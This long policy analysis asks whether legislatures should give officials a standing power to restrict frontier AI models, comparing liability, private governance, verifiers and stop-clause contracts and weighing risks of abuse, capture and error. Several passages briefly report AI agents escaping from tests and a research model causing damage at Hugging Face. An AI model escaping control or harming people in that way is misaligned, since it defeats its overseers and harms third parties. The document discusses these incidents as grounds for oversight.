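The record supports the premise that Congress is slow, but part of the delay comes from disagreement. The most disputed provision in the June draft would override state laws on how companies build models. It would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. A standing power would not settle that kind of dispute, and an agency might have less legitimacy than elected politicians to settle it. The delay also makes Congress less likely to create a standing power at all. The advantage of such a power is that Congress would need to agree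 only once, on the power's terms, rather than each time the danger changed.

### Rules in a crisis and the competence to apply them

The June order against Fable 5 is the main American example of officials restricting a model without published criteria. A standing power could require officials to state their grounds and evidence for a restriction and the conditions for lifting it. But this premise supports an emergency power, so the case for routine limits has to rest on the other four. A new law also might not end improvised restrictions, because the White House could keep making informal requests like the one that got OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

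Ball doubts that a government agency could do the job well. He expects regulators to need advanced AI for their own work, and governments adopt new technology slowly. He also doubts that Congress would provide enough money. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, for example, enforces restrictions on AI chips that both parties have supported, but by his account it is underfunded and relies on outdated computer systems.

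Ball concedes that the British and American AI institutes have recruited capable people. AISI's later work supports this. The institute built a demanding cyber range, tested the leading models on it and was open about the range's flaws. Turning test results into limits whose benefits justify their burdens takes a different skill, and no government has yet shown it for frontier AI over any length of time.

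More staff would help, but competence also depends on whether officials are willing to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how the Swiss financial regulator worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years. The regulator had broad powers and used many of them, but never the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A capable AI regulator could likewise understand a danger and still hesitate to stop a valuable product.

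### Company frameworks with disclosure

A developer knows its models better than any official does and can change a safeguard the same day. If the law requires it to publish its safety framework and test results, customers, researchers and journalists can compare its promises with its conduct. This approach works well for problems that also hurt the developer, such as theft of its model weights or failures that drive away customers.

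Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a more demanding kind of disclosure. A developer would name the person responsible for each major decision, publish how many decisions changed after someone challenged them, and state whether anyone had ever used or tested its power to stop a system. It would also publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. These figures would not show whether a model was safe, because the length of a review doesn't determine its quality. But if checking fell further behind building with each generation, outsiders would have an early warning.

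Disclosure can't make a developer with low standards raise them, and the public may not understand or care what the documents say. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues called self-regulation an important first step but thought it would probably be insufficient without government intervention. Frameworks can complement a standing power, because an official with that power could draw workable rules from them and make the best ones binding on all developers.

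### Liability

Liability can compensate victims, which an operating limit can't, and it leaves a developer free to find the cheapest way of preventing harm. In the invented example, if courts made the developer bear 80% of the $10 billion loss instead of 10%, the probability at which the $80 million limit paid for itself would fall from 16% to 2%, close to the 1.6% threshold for society as a whole.

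Real courts are less exact. Ball cites estimates that victims receive only about half of the money paid in American tort cases, with the rest going to lawyers and other costs. A federal scheme that compensates people for vaccine injuries without ordinary lawsuits delivers about 85% to them. Most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so they set few precedents, and juries can award very different sums for similar injuries. In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, day-care centres and many others struggling to get insurance.

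Ball's main objection concerns misuse by customers. He compares AI to electricity and telephone networks, which people can use for many crimes without the provider having to pay. The comparison seems weaker for hosted AI, because OpenAI and Anthropic already screen requests and refuse many of them, whereas a telephone company doesn't judge each call before connecting it.

Even Ball would keep liability when a developer's own model causes the harm. In 2025 he said that if an OpenAI model escaped from a test and started defrauding strangers, the company could and probably should be liable. The Hugging Face break-in is close to that case. Liability suits such harms well because the victim, the loss and the responsible company are fairly clear.

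Liability works badly when the loss is larger than the company can pay. A developer with $50 million in assets could cover at most 0.5% of a $10 billion loss. Large frontier companies could pay much more, but no payment can bring back the victims of a biological attack. Lawsuits also take years. Liability and a standing power therefore complement each other, unless the law treats compliance with a regulator's limits as a complete defence, which would remove the developer's reason to do more than the regulator requires.

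### Ball's private governance

Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies to regulate AI developers. A developer could choose to join one, meet its published standards and undergo an audit each year. In return, victims could not sue the developer in tort over customers' misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, and every developer under that body would then lose this protection from lawsuits.

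Supporters would say that competition encourages these bodies to find cheaper and better methods, perhaps using AI agents to monitor developers continuously. A body could specialise in open-weight models or robotics. Developers might also share information about dangers more readily with a neutral private body than with an agency that could punish them. The threat of losing protection should deter developers from all joining the most lenient body.

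But the threat to revoke a body's licence becomes less credible as more companies depend on that body. If most of the industry belonged to it, revoking its licence could expose innocent developers to enormous lawsuits. The commission might hesitate for the same reason bank regulators hesitate to close a very large bank.

Membership is also voluntary, which limits how strict the standards can be. Suppose compliance costs a developer $80 million a year and protects it from misuse claims that it expects to cost $30 million. The developer would join only if the certificate were worth at least another $50 million in sales. It might be worth that much to developers selling to regulated industries, for whom Ball thinks certification could be very valuable. Otherwise, the private body has to relax its standards or lose the member.

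Victims would bear part of the cost, because they would lose the right to sue a careful developer. Ball suggests the full protection could apply only below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Above it, the law would presume the developer had taken reasonable care, but victims could try to prove otherwise.

This plan handles ordinary misuse better than emergencies. Ball deliberately denies the commission broad power to make rules, so it could revoke a certificate but could not order a dangerous model offline. His plan therefore competes with a standing power more directly than the other alternatives do. A government could still combine the two by letting private bodies set routine standards while it keeps the power to stop a model.

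### Licensed verifiers

Mandatory verification would require developers to submit to outside checks as a condition of doing business. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the June draft of the Great American AI Act would require large developers to be audited twice a year by licensed verifiers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* supports mandatory outside audits, with civil and criminal penalties for serious breaches.

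Verifiers are good at finding broken promises, missing tests and weak reasoning, but less good at catching dangers that nobody knows how to test for. There is also no established market of qualified firms, and a verifier that depends on a developer's fees may be reluctant to criticise that developer. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that the auditor Arthur Andersen earned millions from the energy company Enron and approved its accounts before both companies collapsed.

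Under ARI's proposal, private verifiers could help check whether a developer follows its framework, but government examiners would always decide whether the framework is good enough, because that amounts to making policy. The government would do all the examinations at first. Once there were enough qualified verifiers, both the government and a verifier chosen by the developer would examine each developer. Eventually the government could assign a second verifier in place of its own team, but it would still do a share of the examinations in every field to keep its skills up.

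Dividing the work between verifiers and a regulator makes sense, because a verifier can report a bad result but can't order a developer to fix it. Verifiers need a regulator with a standing power to order fixes, and the regulator could use verifiers to examine more developers than its own staff could.

### A contract with a stop clause

In September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with the same access as employees. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that these evaluators could warn but not stop anything. They propose a contract that lets an outside supervisor halt a training run above a compute threshold, the release of a model above a capability level, or the use of autonomous agents outside a sandbox. Developers would pay into a common fund, so that none of them paid its own supervisor. A concern would go to a named manager, then to the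 board, then to an independent body, with a deadline at each step.

Such a contract could start without waiting for Congress and cover developers in several countries. The power to stop would take effect only once a set number of developers had signed, so no developer would have to commit alone. For the companies that signed, the contract could prevent the same harms as a standing power, including some from unreleased models.

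AI developers could instead agree by contract to supervise each other, as banks did through the New York clearing house before the United States had a central bank. The clearing house examined members when rumours spread, and suspended or expelled those that failed. But an expelled bank lost access to a service it needed, while an AI developer could leave its contract and carry on unless its cloud providers, insurers or customers insisted on supervision. If a developer broke the contract, a court might award money without forcing it to stop training. An agreement among rivals to hold back products could also raise antitrust concerns.

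Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a contract can't replace law, because a developer is most likely to withdraw when the stakes are highest. The independent body they have in mind doesn't exist yet. Three of the four also work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. The contract looks most useful as a trial, in which supervisors could learn what evidence they need before a legislature writes their powers into law.

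### A separate statute for each problem

A legislature could also pass a separate law for each danger. Elected politicians would make the difficult choices in public, officials would have little discretion to misuse, and companies would know exactly what the law forbids. This is the best approach for harms that are easy to define and unlikely to change, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It also suits lasting duties, such as protecting whistleblowers.

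Setting each limit by statute is a poor fit for dangers that change with each model. A law passed in early 2026 to stop models from writing attack code would not have dealt with agents that escaped from a test in July. Congress would have needed a second law for the test environment and perhaps a third for monitoring. A standing power also needs a statute, so the two approaches conflict only over how much detail the legislature should write into law. The statute should contain at least the permanent prohibitions.

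### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google asked for

The developers' positions may be a good indication of which laws can pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the most pro-regulatory state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. All three developers published federal proposals that month.

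Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) went furthest. It asks for independent evaluation and published risk reports at least every six months, and sets out options for an agency with power to block or deter unsafe models. The agency could act if a required report or evaluation was missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or biased or had too little time or access, or if the developer or the evaluator found a significant catastrophic risk despite the safeguards. Remedies could include fines, a ban on further releases and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use.

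Anthropic also lists ways to prevent overreach, such as making the agency go to court, an option it later chose for its draft bill. Another option would forbid the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. The agency then could not act on a danger that government testers had found but a competent evaluator had missed. Anthropic wants Congress to leave state laws in place unless Congress passes a rigorous federal law, and it opposes letting compliance shield companies from lawsuits.

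OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a model. If CAISI missed the legal deadline for any reason, including a staff shortage, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI does propose permanent legal status, more money, easier hiring and classified computers for CAISI, which would make missed deadlines less likely. It also wants annual outside audits, no blanket protection from liability, and a federal law that replaces state rules on the same risks.

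OpenAI's proposed duty to report serious incidents covers "deployed models". On an ordinary reading, that wording might have excluded the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face six weeks later. Independent assessors would periodically examine powerful internal models, but their reviews would not replace immediate incident reports.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* suggests a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO, which the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. One model for FARO is FINRA, the industry body that regulates American stockbrokers. New Project Media's *Google white paper outlines regulatory path for AI energy infrastructure* reports that developers would follow their own frameworks at first and undergo annual audits of their procedures, with confidential reports to FARO. The audits could later become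 reviews of whether developers meet common standards. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, describes the audits as voluntary. FINRA can expel a firm that breaks its rules, and brokers generally need to belong to it to do business with the public. FARO would have no comparable power over a developer that was free to ignore it.

The proposals would matter most if a developer wanted to release a model that had failed its tests. OpenAI chose to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but under OpenAI's blueprint, a less cautious company could have released such a model after publishing CAISI's findings and its own response. Under Anthropic's strongest option, an agency could have sought to ban the release if an evaluator had judged the risk catastrophic.

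## Could the power be abused, captured or do more harm than good?

It could, and two of the dangers are already visible in the United States. In August 2026 a federal court found that officials had illegally punished an AI developer for criticising them. The government's testing centre also lacks the money and independence to check officials' claims. Careful drafting of the law can reduce most of the dangers, but it helps least when the regulator has too few experts or developers are outside its jurisdiction.

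### Punishing a disfavoured company

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the US executive can already declare a model dangerous without meeting a threshold, publishing its reasons or facing an appeal. A president could use that freedom against a company he considers "too woke". Emil Michael, a Pentagon official who helps lead Trump's Super Intelligence Force, has said the government would probably impose export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". Cato says this may be jawboning, in which officials threaten a company into agreeing to something "voluntarily".

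Anthropic has challenged such a decision in court, so Cato goes too far when it says that a company has no way to do so. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, labelled the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

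The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) ruled most of this illegal on 27 August. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo, finished after officials had already taken two of the three measures it was meant to justify. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic had a back door into its models after delivery, which the government no longer defended. That left only the argument that officials could not trust a company that criticised them in the press. Days before the ban, Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The court concluded that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them.

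A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld the narrower Pentagon ban, which rested on a different statute. The California case depended partly on a law about sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, two of the three judges held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever the motive. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements. The dissenting judge warned that officials could now designate any contractor that enforces restrictions they dislike. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

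The best reply to Cato's complaint about power without rules is that a good statute would supply them. The Washington ruling shows how much depends on the wording. A phrase as loose as "otherwise manipulate" can give officials the freedom the statute was supposed to remove. The Kill Switch Act's definition of losing control of a system is about as loose.

Even a tightly drafted law can't prevent selective enforcement. Officials could apply a valid rule to a company they dislike and overlook the same behaviour by one they favour. Requiring officials to run the same tests on every covered developer, and to publish decisions not to act as well as decisions to act, would at least make unequal treatment visible.

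### When is a limit on a model a limit on speech?

The First Amendment limits how American officials may regulate speech, and courts have long treated some software as speech. In *Bernstein* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that requiring a licence to export encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it happens. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

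The strength of First Amendment protection depends on what the government wants to restrict. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A restriction aimed at what a program does must serve an important interest and not burden much more speech than necessary. If the government objects to the message, it generally must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means available, and it usually loses.

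Courts have not yet settled whether a model's answers are speech under the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court indicated that the amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to show, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether that would hold if the company left those choices to an AI. In a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida said in May 2025 that she was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The two Anthropic rulings of 2026 do little to settle the question, because the retaliation claim concerned the company's own public statements.

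If courts do treat the answers as speech, different limits would probably fare very differently:

- A rule that an agent needs approval before acting on outside networks restricts conduct, so a free-speech challenge would be weak.
- A rule against explaining how to make a pathogen depends on content and would face closer scrutiny. It might well survive, since the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to terrorist groups in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010).
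- A rule against "biased" political answers would almost certainly fail.
- A shutdown of a whole service would also stop a great deal of harmless speech, so officials would have to explain why a narrower measure wasn't enough. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), however, the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market.

Under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censor had to go to court quickly and prove its case there. If judges saw an AI stop order as censorship of content, ARI's 72-hour rule would come close to meeting that standard. The FRONTIER Act's delay before most court challenges would be less likely to meet it, even with the exception for constitutional claims.

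Informal pressure is harder to challenge than a formal order. The Supreme Court held unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private parties into suppressing speech that the officials dislike. But a developer would have to prove both the threat and its connection to speech, and a developer that needs the government's goodwill may prefer not to sue.

### Rules that suit the biggest companies

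A regulator can end up protecting the companies it supervises. The standard American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airlines' routes and fares. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic service and approved none. Congress ended the board's control of both a few years later. Large AI developers could likewise help write limits that their smaller rivals can't meet.

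Research doesn't show that regulators are always captured. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) compared federal and state supervisors who alternated, on a fixed schedule, in examining the same American banks. The federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings about twice as often. The difference seemed to come from state officials' concern for the local economy and partly from their smaller resources. The study found no sign that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped to work for banks later. This suggests that a regulator's funding and mission affect how strict it is.

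Rules can also favour large companies even when nobody has captured the regulator. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) studied the European privacy law that took effect in 2018. Websites soon used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and the market for those suppliers became about 17% more concentrated, with Google gaining share.

Suppose complying with an AI law costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion and 4% for one with $500 million. A high coverage threshold spares companies below it, but a growing challenger faces a sudden cost when it reaches the threshold. Duties that increase in steps with capability would make that rise more gradual. Mehta suggests them, along with free compliance software and grants for academic and non-profit developers.

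Thresholds don't help when large developers lobby for weak rules, since those developers are above any threshold. Mehta's other precautions address this better. He would require officials to disclose private meetings with companies, wait before taking jobs at AI developers and share rule-making with outside panels. A statute could also forbid the regulator from considering how a limit affects existing companies' market share. That would rule out the Civil Aeronautics Board's worst practice, but companies could still lobby the legislature that writes the statute.

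### Does the regulator know enough?

The US centre that tests frontier models, formerly CAISI, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that AISI has almost six times the centre's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding ratios differ because Transformer counts a temporary loan that raised the centre's funding to about $15 million in fiscal 2026. Both imply that AISI gets roughly $80–90 million a year.

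The European Commission's AI Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its safety unit, when a member of the European Parliament asked about its capacity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The trade outlet Forkast puts the total at about 165 after a round of new posts. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

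| Body | Staff | Money | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Less than a third of AISI's | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million from a loan in fiscal 2026 | By voluntary agreement |
| AISI (UK) | More than 100 technical staff | Roughly $80–90 million a year | By voluntary agreement |
| AI Office (EU) | About 165, with over 40 in the safety unit at the earlier count | Inadequate for its tasks, according to Pour Demain | Can demand it by law |

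The AI Office has the strongest right of access but a small safety unit, while AISI has a large technical staff but no right of access. According to IFP, an innovation policy think tank, the US agency that protects critical infrastructure still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release.

More money would help the American centre. IFP estimates that the centre needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. The White House requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, and a House bill would provide $20 million a year. FedScoop reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million.

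More money would not make the centre independent, though. Transformer reports that the White House removed the centre's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, and that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The centre tested Anthropic's model days before the June export order, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Supporters of closer ties told AP that the ties could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Closer ties could also make its findings more likely to affect decisions, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether officials had altered the findings to suit a decision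 already made.

A regulator doesn't need to know as much as the companies if the law makes developers prove that their safeguards work and gives outside testers a right of access, but it does need enough experts to recognise a bad argument. AISI seems to have enough for cybersecurity. According to Transformer, the American centre has strong researchers but too few to supervise several frontier developers at once.

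### What a mistaken limit costs

Officials have a personal reason to be too strict. Everyone can see the victims if a model they allowed helps someone carry out an attack, but nobody can name the people who lost out because officials blocked a model that would have found a treatment or prevented a fraud. The estimates for faster drug approval suggest that these invisible losses can be larger than the visible ones.

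The problem is most serious in cybersecurity, where a two-month delay for everyone could halve defenders' estimated four-month lead over attackers who rely on open-weight models. A limit that gives vetted defenders access from the first day avoids most of that loss, but it doesn't help small, unvetted organisations.

Sudden interruptions are sometimes avoidable too. The Pentagon declared that removing Claude was an "urgent national security interest", but allowed up to 180 days to remove it from its own systems. Fable 5's customers had no such notice in June. The cases differ because the Pentagon didn't claim that criminals were about to misuse Claude. But if officials can safely give the government six months, they should have to explain why a hospital gets no notice.

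Having to pay compensation for mistaken orders would make officials consider the cost of those mistakes. American law seldom requires compensation for temporary restrictions. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a building ban of nearly three years did not automatically require payment. A statute could still require compensation for developers and their customers when a court finds that an order lacked the required evidence.

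At the hypothetical $20 million a day used earlier, an 18-day stop would cost a developer $360 million, or 36 times CAISSI's annual appropriation. If the regulator had to compensate developers from its own budget, it would be afraid to issue an order. Compensation should come from general government funds and be capped, and a developer that hid relevant test results should get none.

### When the minimum becomes the goal

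Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warns that a legal standard can create "a sort of false baseline of safety". In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he predicts that companies would meet the government's requirements and stop there "as opposed to competing on safety". The public might also trust a model too much because it had passed an official test.

Car safety offers some support for both Thierer and his critics. In 2012 an American research institute funded by insurers introduced a crash test in which only the front corner of a car hits a barrier. Of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury models it tested, only three earned a good or acceptable rating, although all 11 were legal to sell. The manufacturers had evidently not protected drivers from a kind of crash that the existing tests missed. After the ratings were published, many manufacturers redesigned their cars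 to do better, so the legal minimum had not ended competition on safety.

An AI regulator could encourage the same competition by publishing how far each model exceeds the minimum, and by adding new tests without giving developers the details in advance. Keeping liability in place would also help. But public pressure would probably be weaker for AI, because buyers can compare crash ratings far more easily than the results of a test for sabotage. Thierer's warning would apply most strongly to dangers that no official test covers.

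Thierer also worries about control over communication systems. A 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because critics thought giving the government central control would create a single point of failure. An attacker who stole the government's credentials could have caused an outage. The current AI bills avoid the worst version of this problem because the company keeps the switch and the official sends it an order, though the company would still have to check that the order was genuine.

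### Will development move elsewhere?

Thierer argues that strict limits could put American developers at a disadvantage because "American law does not govern Chinese systems". He cites drones, for which the United States required years of approvals while China was more permissive and came to dominate the market. The example gives his argument some support, but Chinese drone makers also had cheap manufacturing and a large domestic supply chain. American regulators have approved some commercial drone deliveries since 2019, so the rules slowed the industry but did not shut it down.

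Computing can move abroad quickly when a government bans it outright. China had almost half the world's Bitcoin mining capacity in April 2021. After a crackdown that spring and summer, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance recorded its share as zero in July, while the American share rose from about 17% in April to about 35% in August. By early 2022 China's recorded share was back to about a fifth, which suggests many miners had carried on in secret. Frontier AI would be harder to move, because it needs enormous data centres, scarce staff and chips subject to export controls, but a complete ban could still push some work abroad or underground.

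Milder rules seem more likely to keep products out of a market than to drive developers out of their home country. In July 2024 Meta said that it would not release its next multimodal Llama model in the European Union because the rules there were too unpredictable. European customers lost access, but Meta did not need to move its researchers. How much development moves abroad therefore depends on the type of limit. Keeping monitors running during dangerous tests costs much less than building a data centre in another country, whereas a long ban on training could give developers enough reason to move.

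Thierer is only partly right about foreign systems. A government can apply its rules to any company that sells in its market, as the EU does to American developers, so a Chinese service with American customers would have to comply or leave. But domestic law can't control what a foreign developer does with a model internally, or recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

Agreements between governments would help to close that gap. Mehta thinks common minimum standards in the United States, the EU and a third major jurisdiction would close much of it, even without universal agreement. If the third were not China, the standards would do more to stop American developers from moving to friendly countries than to restrain Chinese developers. A promise between Washington and Beijing to warn each other about escaped agents would require much less trust than a limit on training, because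 neither would have to inspect the other's data centres or give up a lead.

### Which safeguards fit which danger?

| Danger | Most useful safeguards | What they leave |
|---|---|---|
| Political abuse | Narrow statutory criteria, published reasons, court review | Selective enforcement and informal threats |
| Restraint of speech | Limits on actions instead of opinions; the least restrictive measure | Unsettled law on whether model output is speech |
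| Capture | Duties that rise in steps, public records of meetings, a ban on protecting market share | Lobbying of the legislature |
| Lack of competence | Guaranteed funding and access, independent officials | A shortage of experts |
| Mistaken limits | The least restrictive measure, expiry dates, compensation | Benefits that nobody notices losing |
| False reassurance | Continued liability, published scores, new tests | Dangers that nobody has tested for |
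| Displacement | Rules for all who sell in the market, agreements with other governments | Foreign internal use and open weights |

Some of these safeguards conflict, such as speed and prior review, and the two Anthropic rulings treated that conflict differently. The California court found that the government had shown no urgency, so Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the ban. The Washington court accepted review afterwards because the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly. A statute could settle the matter by requiring a hearing first unless the official explains in writing why even a day's delay would be dangerous.

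Published reasons can help attackers if they describe a jailbreak that still works. The official could give the full evidence to the court and the developer immediately, publish a summary the same day and release the rest after the developer has fixed the flaw. Without a deadline for that last step, officials could use security as an excuse to withhold the rest indefinitely.

A ban on moving quickly between the regulator and AI companies reduces conflicts of interest but also leaves the regulator fewer people to hire. The EU's AI Office was still looking for the head of its safety unit and its lead scientific adviser more than a year after it began work, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Setting a shorter waiting period for junior technical staff than for senior officials, and barring everyone from deciding a former employer's case, would restrict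 hiring less.

Making the deciding official independent of the president would protect developers from political orders, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Seila Law* (2020) that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing the single director of a powerful agency at will. Congress could instead require a panel of technical experts to make a written finding before any limit lasts more than a few days, and to publish it whether or not the official agrees. The president could still replace a cautious official, but would find it harder to change the panel's evidence.
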